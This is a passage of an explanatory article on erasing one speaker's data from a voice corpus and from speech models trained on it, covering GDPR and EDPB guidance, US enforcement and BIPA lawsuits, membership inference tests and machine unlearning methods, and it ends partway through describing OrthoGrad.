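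2. The maintainers confirm that they have received the request and check that it comes from the email address on her account. They don't ask for a voice sample. They normally have one month to act, and can take up to two more for a complex request if they tell her why within the first month.
3. They take her clips off the download page at once, so the number of copies stops growing while they do the rest.
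4. They use the linking file to find speaker 417. The search covers the 216 published clips, the 24 they left out because of her brother, rejected recordings, transcripts, metadata and embeddings.
5. They check whether an exception applies and write down the answer. With 1,000 speakers, the research exception doesn't justify refusing her.
6. They delete the files from their working systems and the host's history. It isn't always safe to edit backups, which protect the whole corpus after an attack or a failure. The EDPB accepts this, but expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if they restore a backup. The maintainers therefore keep a list of her clip numbers, without her name, until the last old backup expires.
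7. They publish a new version, withdraw the old one and correct the speaker count and total hours. If Ana was in the test set, they also recalculate the published scores.
8. They send the withdrawal list to everyone on the download register and ask for confirmation. They also contact the hosts of any mirrors they know about.
9. They tell Ana what they have deleted, whom they have informed and which copies they couldn't reach. If they have refused any part of her request, they explain why, and tell her that she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.
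10. They delete the link between Ana and speaker 417 once they no longer need it to deal with late replies, keeping only a short record that they handled her request.

Two of the recipients in step 8 have trained models on the corpus. The maintainers ask them to delete Ana's clips, transcripts and embeddings, and to say which models were trained on that data. Deleting the files does not change the models' parameters.

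## Whether a trained model still contains the speaker's data

Suppose the game studio trained a speech synthesiser on the corpus and the other organisation trained a dictation recogniser on it. Both have since deleted Ana's clips, transcripts and embeddings. Article 17 of the GDPR covers personal data in any form, so if the models contain data about Ana, her erasure request may cover them too. If they don't, deleting the files may be enough, even though her clips helped to set the models' parameters.

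The answer also matters to companies that never had the audio. If the recogniser contains personal data, each company that downloads it needs a legal basis for keeping it, and the developer would normally have to pass Ana's request on to those companies.

### Hamburg's view of language models

The best-known argument that models contain no personal data comes from *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that, in some contexts, "ller" becomes a likely continuation of "Mü". The authority concludes that the model contains learned relationships between tokens and no information about a person called Mia Müller.

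The DPA then compares these relationships between tokens with things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or something that belongs to them, whereas a token doesn't, and in the DPA's view neither does the probability that one token follows another.

The DPA acknowledges that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce their training data, but doubts that this proves storage. A model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and an outsider can't tell whether it did without the training data. Attacks also take expertise and money and might be illegal under German law, while the Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. On this view, Ana could exercise her rights over what a dictation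 system receives and writes, but not over the model inside it. Unlawful training also wouldn't make later use of the model unlawful.

The argument about fragments is weak. A text file also stores "Mia Müller" as ten numbers, each standing for a character that appears in many other files, and it still contains her name. The criterion should be whether someone can recover the name. The DPA's argument about attacks is better because it depends on how difficult and reliable extraction is, which researchers can test.

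Other authorities were divided. In 2023 the Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from personal data but not the data itself. The authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, was more cautious. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority held in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from the numbers an AI system uses to encode data. Providers must therefore assess, it said, whether outsiders can obtain personal data as output.

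### The EDPB's case-by-case test

In December 2024, at the request of the Irish regulator, the European Data Protection Board rejected the idea that a finished model is always anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information from training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if it looks nothing like the original. A model counts as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

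- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by using the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

The likelihood that the model reveals personal data must be insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to extract it, so a low average likelihood is not enough. A recogniser that reveals nothing about 999 speakers but reveals the name of Ana's doctor would fail this test.

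A developer that calls its model anonymous has to document why. Regulators should consider people who gain access to the model without permission, as well as direct access to its parameters, especially when the developer publishes them. In guidance from July 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, built on this approach and said it expects developers to test their models with attacks before calling them anonymous.

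Some models can't be considered anonymous because developers designed them to supply data about the people whose data they were trained on. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) proposed a more exact way to check other cases. Suppose a developer trains one model on the full corpus and another on the same corpus without Ana's clips. If people can infer something about Ana equally well from both models, the inference comes from general knowledge or from data about other people. If they can infer it only from the first model, the inference relies on her data.

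For example, both models might complete "I'm nervous about my" with "biopsy" because several speakers mentioned one. If only the model trained on *D* completes "my biopsy is with Doctor" with the right surname, Ana's clips are the likely source. Two training runs differ slightly even on identical data, so a careful developer would repeat the comparison.

An inference must also be "specific and meaningful" to count against anonymity. It must concern one identifiable person, and using it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests.

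The draft guidelines weaken Hamburg's argument about attacks. The EDPB believes time and cost usually don't stop people from using known techniques, and it expects AI agents to make these techniques cheaper still. Regulators can generally assume that people obey the law, but not when evidence shows a concrete risk that they will use illegal means. A contractual ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so a developer can't make a model anonymous just by forbidding extraction in its licence. The guidelines aren't final, and the public could comment on them until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

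On the same day, the EDPB adopted a second draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It identifies memorisation as an additional privacy risk because others could use the memorised information for any purpose. In Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads the draft as an admission that developers can't yet really delete personal data from a trained model. The firm criticises the board for treating output filters as protection when the data remain in the model's parameters.

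That criticism is strongest for models that people can download, since users can remove a filter. If the recogniser runs only on the company's servers, a filter could keep customers from seeing the name of Ana's doctor. But the company would still hold the name, and an employee or a thief with access to the parameters might recover it.

### Legislation and court rulings since then

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed a definition of personal data that might have let companies avoid the question. A company with only the model could have argued more easily that it had no realistic means of identifying Ana. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that member states removed that definition from a draft in February 2026. They also kept it out of their October position.

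The Commission's proposed exception for stray sensitive data also covers data that developers find in a model, which would make no sense if Hamburg's data protection authority were right that models do not contain personal data.

Two copyright rulings from November 2025 differed on whether a model's parameters contain copies of its training data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that song lyrics remained in OpenAI's language models, because short prompts could retrieve them almost unchanged, and that this amounted to copying. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image generator wasn't an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it didn't store them. Copyright law protects a work's expression, not a person's privacy, so neither ruling decides Ana's case. But the Munich court considered what users could extract,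 which is similar to the EDPB's approach.

Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". A Californian's request that a business delete her information may therefore extend to a model that can output it.

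Read literally, the amendment covers almost every speech recogniser, because accurate transcripts often contain personal information. Mozilla's rule on outputs is just as broad for the same reason. A more sensible reading would cover only personal information that the system can supply by itself. The bill also doesn't specify how a business should delete one person's information from millions of parameters.

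### Words, voices and membership

A model could retain three different things from Ana's clips.

| What remains | How someone would notice | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised words | The recogniser writes a name from her messages that nobody has just spoken | Something Ana said |
| Memorised voice | A model produces speech that sounds like her without a sample of her voice | How Ana sounds |
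| Detectable membership | The recogniser does better on her clips than on similar new ones | That her clips were probably in the training data |

Uncompressed speech for ASR typically takes up about 115 megabytes an hour, so 670 hours come to 77 gigabytes. A recogniser with 100 million four-byte parameters takes up only 0.4 gigabytes, so it couldn't store the whole corpus. But Ana's 36 minutes take up only about 69 megabytes, so size alone doesn't rule out that the model stores some of them. The transcripts are far smaller, at roughly 36 megabytes for the whole corpus if speakers average 150 words a minute.

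Training also rewards a recogniser more for retaining words than for retaining sound. The recogniser is trained to output the right text, without having to reproduce anyone's voice. Learning that "Doctor" often precedes a certain surname can help it transcribe unclear speech.

Researchers at Google showed in 2022 that recognisers can reveal words from their training data. They replaced names in the training recordings with noise and ran the altered recordings through the recogniser. It sometimes wrote the original name, whereas a recogniser that had learned only general patterns should have left a gap or guessed a common name. In later work, researchers recovered names even from an encoder pre-trained on audio without transcripts, after they had fine-tuned it to produce text.

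This attack works best for someone who already knows most of the sentence. The acquaintance with Ana's old voice message could try it to find out a name he had missed, but a stranger wouldn't know what to play. An attacker also can't be sure that a plausible name is the right one, so a comparison with a model trained without Ana would be very useful.

Recognisers can also produce training text without an attack. Users of OpenAI's Whisper found that it sometimes transcribed silence as subtitle credits or as "thanks for watching". These phrases appeared many times in its training data, so they are poor evidence that a recogniser would reproduce a remark Ana made once, but they show why the EDPB's test includes accidental disclosure.

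The experiments with masked names tested older recognisers than those in use today. Many newer systems attach a large language model to a speech encoder. This may give them more capacity to memorise text, and it makes the debate about language models directly relevant to speech recognition. But developers often train on so much speech that any single speaker's contribution is tiny, and they may remove repeated recordings, which models are most likely to memorise.

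Shamsabadi and colleagues fed clips of speakers into a recogniser and identified the speakers from its representation of speech sounds. Their result showed that the recogniser preserves traits of the voice it is processing, not that its parameters contain the voices from its training data. Someone who has the dictation model but no recording of Ana can't extract her voice in this way.

When a developer adapts a recogniser to Ana alone, every change from the general version comes from her recordings, so comparing the two versions might reveal something about her speech. In a model trained on 1,000 people, all of them have influenced the same parameters. A 2026 unlearning study, discussed below, looks for remaining traces of speakers' data layer by layer.

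### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a test of whether a recording or speaker was in a model's training data. It uses the fact that training makes the correct transcripts of the training clips more probable. For a clip *x* with transcript *y*, a simple measure of the recogniser's error is:

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The loss on a clip is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the recogniser assigns to the correct transcript. If it gives one of Ana's training clips a probability of 0.8 and a similar new clip 0.5, the losses are about 0.22 and 0.69. A low loss therefore suggests that a clip was in the training data, but doesn't prove it, because some new clips are also easy to transcribe.

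To decide how low a clip's loss must be to count as evidence that the model was trained on it, the tester trains a separate recogniser, called a shadow model. The tester knows which clips the shadow model was trained on, so a second program can learn how their losses differ from those of other clips. The tester then applies that program to losses from the model under investigation.

*Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* (Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues, 2024) tested membership inference on a speech recogniser trained on 300 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. It measured the recogniser's losses on the original clips and on versions with added noise, some of it random and some designed to cause as many errors as possible.

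One test was whether an individual clip could be identified as training data when other clips of the same reader had also been used in training. The other was whether a reader could be identified as someone the recogniser had been trained on, using only clips it hadn't been trained on. In each test, half the cases had been in the training data, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

The table gives the best result in each column. "Found" means the share of members detected when the test wrongly flagged 1% of non-members.

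| Tester's shadow model | Accuracy, clips | Accuracy, speakers | Found, clips | Found, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The investigated model itself | 88.3% | 79.8% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| Same design, other recordings | 86.6% | 79.7% | 12.8% | 8.5% |
| Different design, other recordings | 69.8% | 74.9% | 6.0% | 6.6% |

The top row is an upper limit, since a real tester wouldn't already know which recordings were in the investigated model. Even under those ideal conditions, when the tester could see only the recogniser's transcripts and confidence scores, accuracy fell to about 70% for clips but was still 78% for speakers. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that training minimises the loss on particular clips without specially accounting for speakers, so the losses add little to what the transcripts already reveal about a speaker.

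To support an accusation against a company, a test needs few false alarms, however impressive its accuracy looks. Suppose a lawyer tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. At the best rate for speakers, the test finds about 15 of the 100 and misses the other 85. It also wrongly flags nine people, so fewer than two in three of its flags are right. With a shadow model of a different design, most of the flags would be wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 had been in the data, about 94% of the flags would be right at the best rate, but the test would still miss most of the 500.

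The test judged each clip separately, so combining several of Ana's clips might improve it. But these models were small by today's standards and were trained on the same clips 60 times, which makes traces easier to detect. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech and went through the data only two or three times. The 2024 percentages therefore may not apply to a current commercial recogniser.

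Even a perfect membership test wouldn't recover Ana's recording. The tester must already have a clip of her, and a test of individual clips requires the exact clip in question. The test produces a score, which many different recordings could share. A tester without a recording could adjust random noise until the model's loss on it was low, but would have no reason to expect the result to sound like Ana.

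Whether a model was trained on a person's speech can still matter legally, even if nobody can recover a word of it. The EDPB compares what can be inferred with and without a person's data. A membership inference test would fail on a model trained without that data, so by this comparison the inference relies on it. The EDPB's example is a dataset from which people can infer that someone called Alex belongs to a rowing club.

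Whether being identified as a contributor matters for a particular speaker depends on the corpus. Learning that someone was among the Parkinson's patients in the Speech Accessibility Project would reveal a diagnosis, while learning that Ana contributed to a general corpus reveals much less. It also matters how confident the identification is. The EDPB doesn't count a technique as effective if it correctly infers one employee's salary but nobody can tell which employee's. A test that wrongly flags one person for every two it correctly identifies may not count as effective for the same reason, although the board doesn't require certainty.

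Developers can make these attacks less effective with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the model. As Teixeira and colleagues point out, that would also make it harder to discover that a company had used someone's recordings without permission.

### Why a synthesiser is different

The legal test may give different results for the dictation recogniser and the game studio's synthesiser, even if both learned from the same clips, because the recogniser produces text and the synthesiser produces voices. The result also depends on how the developer built the model.

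| Model | What users can get from it | Likely position under the EDPB's test |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser trained on 1,000 speakers | Text, possibly including a memorised name | Could be anonymous if thorough attacks find nothing |
| Synthesiser fine-tuned on Ana | Speech in her voice | Not anonymous |
| Synthesiser with a numbered voice for each speaker | Speech in the voice of speaker 417 | Probably not anonymous |
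| Synthesiser that copies any sample | The voice in a sample that the user supplies | Depends on what it can produce without a sample |

A synthesiser with numbered voices often contains a table of learned embeddings, one for each speaker in the training data. If row 417 makes the model sound like Ana, the table holds something close to a record of her. Hamburg's argument that relationships between fragments don't identify anyone hardly applies here, because the row is there to reproduce one person's voice. The studio could delete the row, but her recordings would still have influenced the parameters that all the voices share.

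Models that can imitate a voice from a short sample are harder to judge. If the studio gives such a model five seconds of Ana's voice and gets a good imitation, this doesn't show that the model already contained her voice, because it may do equally well for people whose recordings it was never trained on. Comparing it with a model trained without Ana is especially helpful here. If both imitate her equally well from the sample, the ability comes from what they learned about voices in general. The imitation is still likely to be personal data about her, and the studio needs a legal basis for making it.

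The legal basis for training is a separate question, and it can also be a problem for voice cloning. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping use a voice-cloning tool trained without safeguards as an example, according to REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*. Under the draft, a company that builds such a tool can't rely on legitimate interests if it takes none of the suggested precautions, such as an opt-out or protection against memorisation.

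Hamburg may have reached the right conclusion about the recogniser for the wrong reason. A well-tested recogniser that outputs only text might reveal nothing about Ana and so be anonymous in practice. The developer has to show this for its own model, because a model isn't anonymous just because its parameters are numbers.

### When authorities can order a model's deletion

European regulators can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself. The EDPB expects the measure to be proportionate, considering the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. Regulators can also take into account that the developer could retrain the model.

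Ana's withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful, and she is one of 1,000 speakers, so destroying the whole recogniser for her sake would probably be disproportionate. The case for deletion would be much stronger if the developer had taken all the recordings without a legal basis. But if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then really makes it anonymous, the EDPB considers the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. That gives companies an incentive to claim anonymity, so regulators need to check such claims carefully.

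American authorities have ordered companies to delete models without first deciding whether the models contained personal data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, used their photos to develop the technology, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face embeddings it had computed without express consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

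The model's origin was enough to justify that order. Nobody had to extract a face from the model or prove that one user's photo had measurably changed it. The remedy prevents a company from keeping the benefit of data it shouldn't have used, even if the finished model reveals nothing about the people whose data it was.

The Alexa case of 2023 is closer to Ana's situation but led to a narrower order. The FTC and the US Department of Justice accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely, in breach of the federal law on children's online privacy, and of failing to delete every copy of transcripts when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. It also had to delete inactive child profiles and may no longer use recordings covered by a deletion request to create or improve models and other data products.

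Unlike Everalbum, Amazon didn't have to delete the models it had already trained. One likely reason is that Everalbum allegedly built its models with photos it had no proper permission to use that way, while Amazon was accused mainly of keeping recordings too long. Both cases ended in settlements, so they show what the authorities were willing to demand but don't bind courts in later cases.

If the Alexa order applied to Ana's recogniser, the developer would have to leave her clips out of the next version but could keep the current one. Such a rule helps parents and speakers by keeping their recordings out of new models, but it doesn't remove a name that the current model has memorised.

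### The Illinois lawsuits of 2026

In May 2026, a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators began a series of lawsuits in Chicago. In *Rogers v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), filed by the law firm Loevy & Loevy, seven Illinois residents accuse the company of taking their voiceprints without the notice and written release that BIPA requires. The plaintiffs include the broadcaster Carol Marin and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks.

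The plaintiffs argue that NVIDIA can't just delete these voiceprints from a database, because they are "encoded in the parameters" of its models. They want a court to order NVIDIA to identify the sources of its training recordings, destroy the voiceprints, and destroy or retrain the models. They also seek damages of up to $5,000 under each of five provisions of BIPA, which could total $25,000 per person.

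The evidence in the Loevy & Loevy complaint is strongest for speech synthesis. The plaintiffs quote NVIDIA's documentation for its Magpie text-to-speech models, which describes representations of sound that capture "speaker characteristics". They also point out that NVIDIA refined Magpie using software that compares speakers' voices. If NVIDIA ran that software on the plaintiffs' recordings, that might amount to collecting their voiceprints, even if the finished model contained none.

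The complaint also names Canary and Parakeet, two families of speech recognition models whose parameters NVIDIA has published. The claim about these models is much weaker. The plaintiffs allege "on information and belief" that NVIDIA processed the recordings for its other models in the same way, but a speech recogniser doesn't need to reproduce or compare voices. Even if Parakeet was trained on Marin's broadcasts, that wouldn't by itself show that anyone could extract her voiceprint from it.

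Another NVIDIA model, PersonaPlex, offers eighteen fixed voices. If one of them belonged to a plaintiff, NVIDIA could hardly deny that users can reproduce it. But the plaintiffs allege that NVIDIA trained the underlying models on their recordings, which is harder to prove from the output. Magpie can copy a voice from five seconds of audio, but this doesn't show that the speaker was in the training data, because it should also work for speakers who weren't.

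The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) reports nine lawsuits against companies including Apple, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung, Alphabet, Adobe and the speech synthesis company ElevenLabs. The defendants mainly reply that the plaintiffs haven't shown that anyone used their recordings. Apple's lawyers argue that the plaintiffs allege only that the recordings are online and "do not offer any facts to support an inference" that Apple trained on them. Meta calls the claim against it incorrect.

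This is a serious objection, but the plaintiffs don't know what the companies trained on. Membership inference could help with models like Parakeet, whose published parameters give a tester full access. At the detection rates from 2024, though, a negative result would be very weak evidence that a speaker's data wasn't used, and a positive one would need support. Training data disclosed under a court order would be far better evidence, but to get that order the plaintiffs normally have to convince a judge first that their claims are plausible.

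In late July, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the claims (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). In late August the nine cases were still before seven judges, and Apple had asked for one judge to hear them all. The most relevant ruling so far is in the California case *Delgado v. Meta*, where the judge asked whether the company could identify people from their recordings. She didn't have to decide whether a trained model's parameters can be a voiceprint.

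If that test applied to NVIDIA's models, the plaintiffs would need to explain how anyone could identify Marin from the parameters. They might manage this for a synthesiser that reproduces her voice on request. For Parakeet, they would do better to rely on the origin of the data, as the FTC did with Everalbum, and ask NVIDIA to retrain the model without their recordings. Even if they won, copies already downloaded from Hugging Face would remain on other people's computers.

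## Retraining and unlearning after a deletion request

The dictation developer needs a standard for successful removal if it is to remove Ana's influence from its recogniser as well as her clips from its servers. Researchers usually aim for the gold model, which is the model the developer would have if it had trained without her clips.

Let *F* be the forget set, here Ana's 216 clips, and *R* the retain set, the clips of the other 999 speakers. If *T* is the training procedure, a removal method *U* should satisfy:

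*U*(*T*(*F* + *R*)) ≈ *T*(*R*)

Because training involves chance, two models retrained without the deleted data will differ slightly. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as producing the same probability distribution over models as this retraining. Approximate unlearning only has to produce a similar distribution.

The gold model, trained without Ana's clips, transcribes her speech about as well as it does any other stranger's. Unlearning is meant to match that model, so a method that makes the recogniser fail on Ana's voice has not succeeded.

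### Retraining from the beginning

The surest way to get the gold model is to remove Ana's clips, reset the parameters to random values and repeat the whole training run. If the recogniser uses an encoder pre-trained on the same corpus, the developer has to retrain the encoder too. The developer also has to discard any training transcripts that the old recogniser produced, since they could contain a name it had memorised from her messages.

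Retraining is affordable for a corpus of 670 hours. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 was trained on more than 5 million hours. Ana's 36 minutes would be about an eight-millionth of that, and another deletion request could arrive the day after retraining ended.

Even exact removal can reveal whose data was deleted. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes an attack that compares a model's outputs before and after a deletion. Suppose the old recogniser gave the correct transcript of a speaker's clip a probability of 0.8 and the new one gives it 0.5, while the probabilities for other people's clips hardly change. Someone who has that clip and both models can guess that the speaker's data was deleted. The developer should therefore withdraw the old model when it releases the new one.

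### Training in shards

A developer can make exact removal cheaper if it plans for deletions before training. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed a method called SISA, which works like this:

1. The developer divides the data into shards that have no clips in common.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving the parameters before each new slice.
3. To transcribe a recording, it runs all the models and combines their answers.
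4. When someone leaves, it retrains only the models whose shards contain that person's data, starting from the last parameters saved before the affected slice.

Suppose the developer splits the 1,000 speakers into 20 shards of 50. If all of Ana's clips are in one shard, the developer retrains one model on the other 49 speakers, or about 5% of the data. If that shard has ten slices and her clips are all in the eighth, the developer repeats only the last three stages of training.

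If the developer instead distributes individual clips at random, each shard gets about 11 of Ana's 216 clips. The chance that a particular shard gets none is 0.95²¹⁶, or about one in 65,000, so the developer almost certainly has to retrain all 20 models. To shard by speaker, the developer has to know which clips come from the same person. If the maintainers give every clip its own speaker number to make voices harder to link, the developer doesn't have that information, and the maintainers have to assign the shards themselves.

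The saving also shrinks when several people request deletion at once. Deleting ten randomly chosen speakers would affect about eight of the 20 shards on average, so the developer would retrain on about 40% of the data.

Each model learns from only about 33 hours of speech, so it may perform worse on new speakers. *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (2023) lists this weakness and the extra storage needed for the saved models. Speech recognition adds the problem of combining 20 transcripts that may differ in length.

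In *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing*, Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2025) averaged the parameters of the shard models to make a single model, which kept more of its performance after unlearning than ordinary SISA did. They tested it on recognising emotions and detecting depression, where the model picks a label instead of transcribing speech, so the result may not carry over to ASR.

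### Leaving her out of the next version

Many developers regularly train a new recogniser. A developer that does so every six months can leave Ana's recordings out of the next training run at almost no extra cost, along with those of everyone else who has requested deletion since the last one. The new recogniser is as free of her data as if the developer had retrained immediately, but the old one stays in use until then. That delay matters more if the old recogniser has memorised her doctor's name than if her clips only made it slightly better at recognising her accent.

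The new version must not start from the old one's parameters, although developers often do this to save time. Further training on other people's speech doesn't reliably remove what the model learned from Ana, as the forgotten-speaker experiment described below showed.

### A limit set before training

Developers can also limit each speaker's influence before anyone asks to leave. Differential privacy, which Shamsabadi and colleagues used to disguise voices, can also apply to training. Take any two corpora *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one speaker, and any set *S* of models that training might produce. The procedure *T* must satisfy:

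P(*T*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*T*(*D*′) in *S*) + δ

The number δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. To meet the limit, the software calculates how much each speaker would change the parameters, shrinks any contribution above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

This also limits any membership test. If a test wrongly flags 1% of people who weren't in the data, it can correctly flag at most e^ε × 1% + δ of those who were. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the limit is about 2.7%.

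The limit has to apply to each speaker rather than each clip. Suppose a developer guarantees ε = 0.1 for each clip, a factor of about 1.1. For all 216 of Ana's clips together, the guarantee weakens to a factor of e^21.6, or more than two billion, which gives her no meaningful protection.

The noise makes the recogniser less accurate for everyone, and probably most for people with unusual voices, because the training data has few similar speakers. A developer also can't add the guarantee after training. With a small ε, though, the recogniser is already close to one trained without Ana's recordings, so the developer has a reasonable argument for leaving it in use after she withdraws.

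Some unlearning methods offer a similar guarantee, using the same inequality to compare the altered model with a retrained one. Most of them require a convex loss, as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* points out. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with no separate low points where training could end up, but the losses used to train modern speech recognisers aren't convex.

### Gradient ascent

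Most unlearning methods for speech change the finished model without a guarantee. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set. In ordinary training, the software calculates the gradient of the loss, the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the error fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. With θ for the parameters, η for the step size and *L* for the loss:

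training: θ ← θ − η∇*L*(*F* + *R*)

gradient ascent: θ ← θ + η∇*L*(*F*)

Each step of gradient ascent makes the correct transcripts of Ana's clips less probable. Liu (2025), in *Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models*, used gradient ascent on recognisers built around a large language model.

The loss has no upper limit, so training to increase it can continue until the model is useless. Ana and the other speakers all speak English, so increasing the error on her speech can easily damage the parameters the model uses for everyone. Cheng and Amiri (2025) tried this method in *Speech Unlearning* on models that recognise a few spoken keywords, and accuracy on ordinary test recordings fell from 96.1% to 7.1%.

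Developers can counteract the damage by continuing to train on the retain set:

*L*_total = −*L*(*F*) + λ*L*(*R*)

A larger λ protects the other speakers more. Other methods replace the first term. Random labelling trains the model on wrong answers for the forget set, while "bad teaching" trains it to match an incompetent model on that set and the original model on all other data.

### Removing a speaker's trace from one layer

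Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, tried to make a speech recogniser forget certain speakers while still recognising their speech. They fine-tuned HuBERT-base, a pre-trained speech encoder with twelve layers, on VCTK, a corpus of read English. They put 95 speakers in the retain set and five in the forget set, and kept eight out of training as a test group. They also held back a tenth of the recordings by the other 100 speakers to test the model on new recordings of voices it had been trained on.

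Their method has three steps:

1. They attached a small network to the encoder's sixth layer and trained it to distinguish the speakers, leaving the encoder unchanged. This gave them an embedding *z* of each clip.
2. They grouped the forget speakers' embeddings into clusters and calculated the centre *c* of each cluster.
3. They trained the encoder to move each of those embeddings away from its centre, while still transcribing the retained speakers correctly.

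The loss in the third step is:

*L*_total = *L*_ASR(*R*) + *L*_stable(*R*) + *L*_move(*F*)

*L*_move = log(1 + exp((cos(*z*, *c*) − *m*) / τ))

*L*_ASR is the ordinary transcription loss, and *L*_stable keeps the retained speakers' representations stable. *L*_move falls as an embedding turns away from its centre. The margin *m* was zero, and τ controls how sharply the loss changes. If τ were 1, *L*_move would be 1.24 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.69 at a cosine of 0. The forgotten speakers' transcripts don't appear in the loss, so it doesn't reward wrong transcripts of their speech.

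The table gives the WER in per cent and scores from a membership attack on new recordings. A higher score means the attack rates the speakers as more likely to have been in the training data.

| Model | WER, forgotten | Membership, forgotten | WER, retained | Membership, retained | WER, test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90 | 60.1 | 7.75 | 70.4 | 7.69 |
| Gold (retrained) | 11.05 | 52.7 | 7.43 | 69.8 | 7.06 |
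| New method | 9.55 | 52.6 | 7.60 | 74.8 | 7.30 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.61 | 64.4 | 6.91 | 78.0 | 6.57 |
| Further training on the retain set | 8.58 | 60.5 | 6.64 | 70.8 | 6.36 |
| Bad teaching | 7.86 | 53.4 | 6.98 | 74.2 | 6.47 |
| Random labels | 7.60 | 47.6 | 6.91 | 75.1 | 6.64 |
| DUCK (cluster centres) | 8.90 | 58.9 | 7.07 | 74.9 | 6.96 |
| SCRUB (teacher and student models) | 99.56 | 43.0 | 6.79 | 77.6 | 6.33 |

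After gradient ascent, the recogniser got nearly every word from the forgotten speakers wrong, yet the membership attack detected those speakers more easily than before. The new method almost exactly matched the gold model's membership score while keeping the forgotten speakers' word error rate below 10%. Further training on the retain set did not change the membership score, so a new version shouldn't start from the old parameters.

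The word error rates are less convincing. Retraining without the five speakers raised the word error rate on their speech by 2.15 percentage points, but the new method raised it by only 0.65, so the altered recogniser may still benefit from having trained on them. Bad teaching also came within a point of the gold membership score, and with only five forgotten speakers, such a small gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

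The new method also raised the retained speakers' membership score from 70.4 to 74.8, whereas the score after real retraining was 69.8. Granting one person's request this way might therefore make the remaining speakers slightly easier to detect in the training data. The other unlearning methods that Ok and colleagues compared had a similar or larger effect.

They chose the sixth layer after running the attack on every layer. In the early layers, the attack distinguished the forgotten speakers more than 80% of the time even in the gold model, which had never been trained on them. Voices sound different, so high accuracy in these layers can't show whether a model was trained on those speakers. At the sixth layer, the attack's accuracy fell to 52% for the gold model but was still 75% for the original, which is good evidence that training on these speakers had left a trace there. The gap disappeared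 in the final layers, which mostly represent the words.

The attack used logistic regression, a classifier that can separate members from non-members only with a flat boundary. A more flexible attack might find traces that this one missed. VCTK also differs from Ana's voice messages because it consists of clean recordings of read sentences.

The method also needs the forgotten speakers' recordings, whereas retraining needs only those of the other speakers. The dictation developer has already deleted Ana's. A developer that plans to use unlearning has to do it before deleting the clips, and tell the speaker why it is keeping them a little longer.

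### Forgetting Ana or failing on her voice

Some research on "speaker unlearning" has almost the opposite goal. Shamsian and colleagues wanted a recogniser to stop transcribing a particular person, because some people may want to opt out of recognition. They worked with Whisper-Tiny and removed one LibriSpeech reader at a time.

Their method, OrthoGrad, reduces the harm that gradient ascent does to other speakers. It calculates a separate gradient for each clip in a small batch from the retain set, and finds perpendicular directions *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that span those gradients. It then removes these directions from the forget set's gradient *g*:

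*g*⊥ = *g* − Σ (*g* · *q*ᵢ) *q*ᵢ

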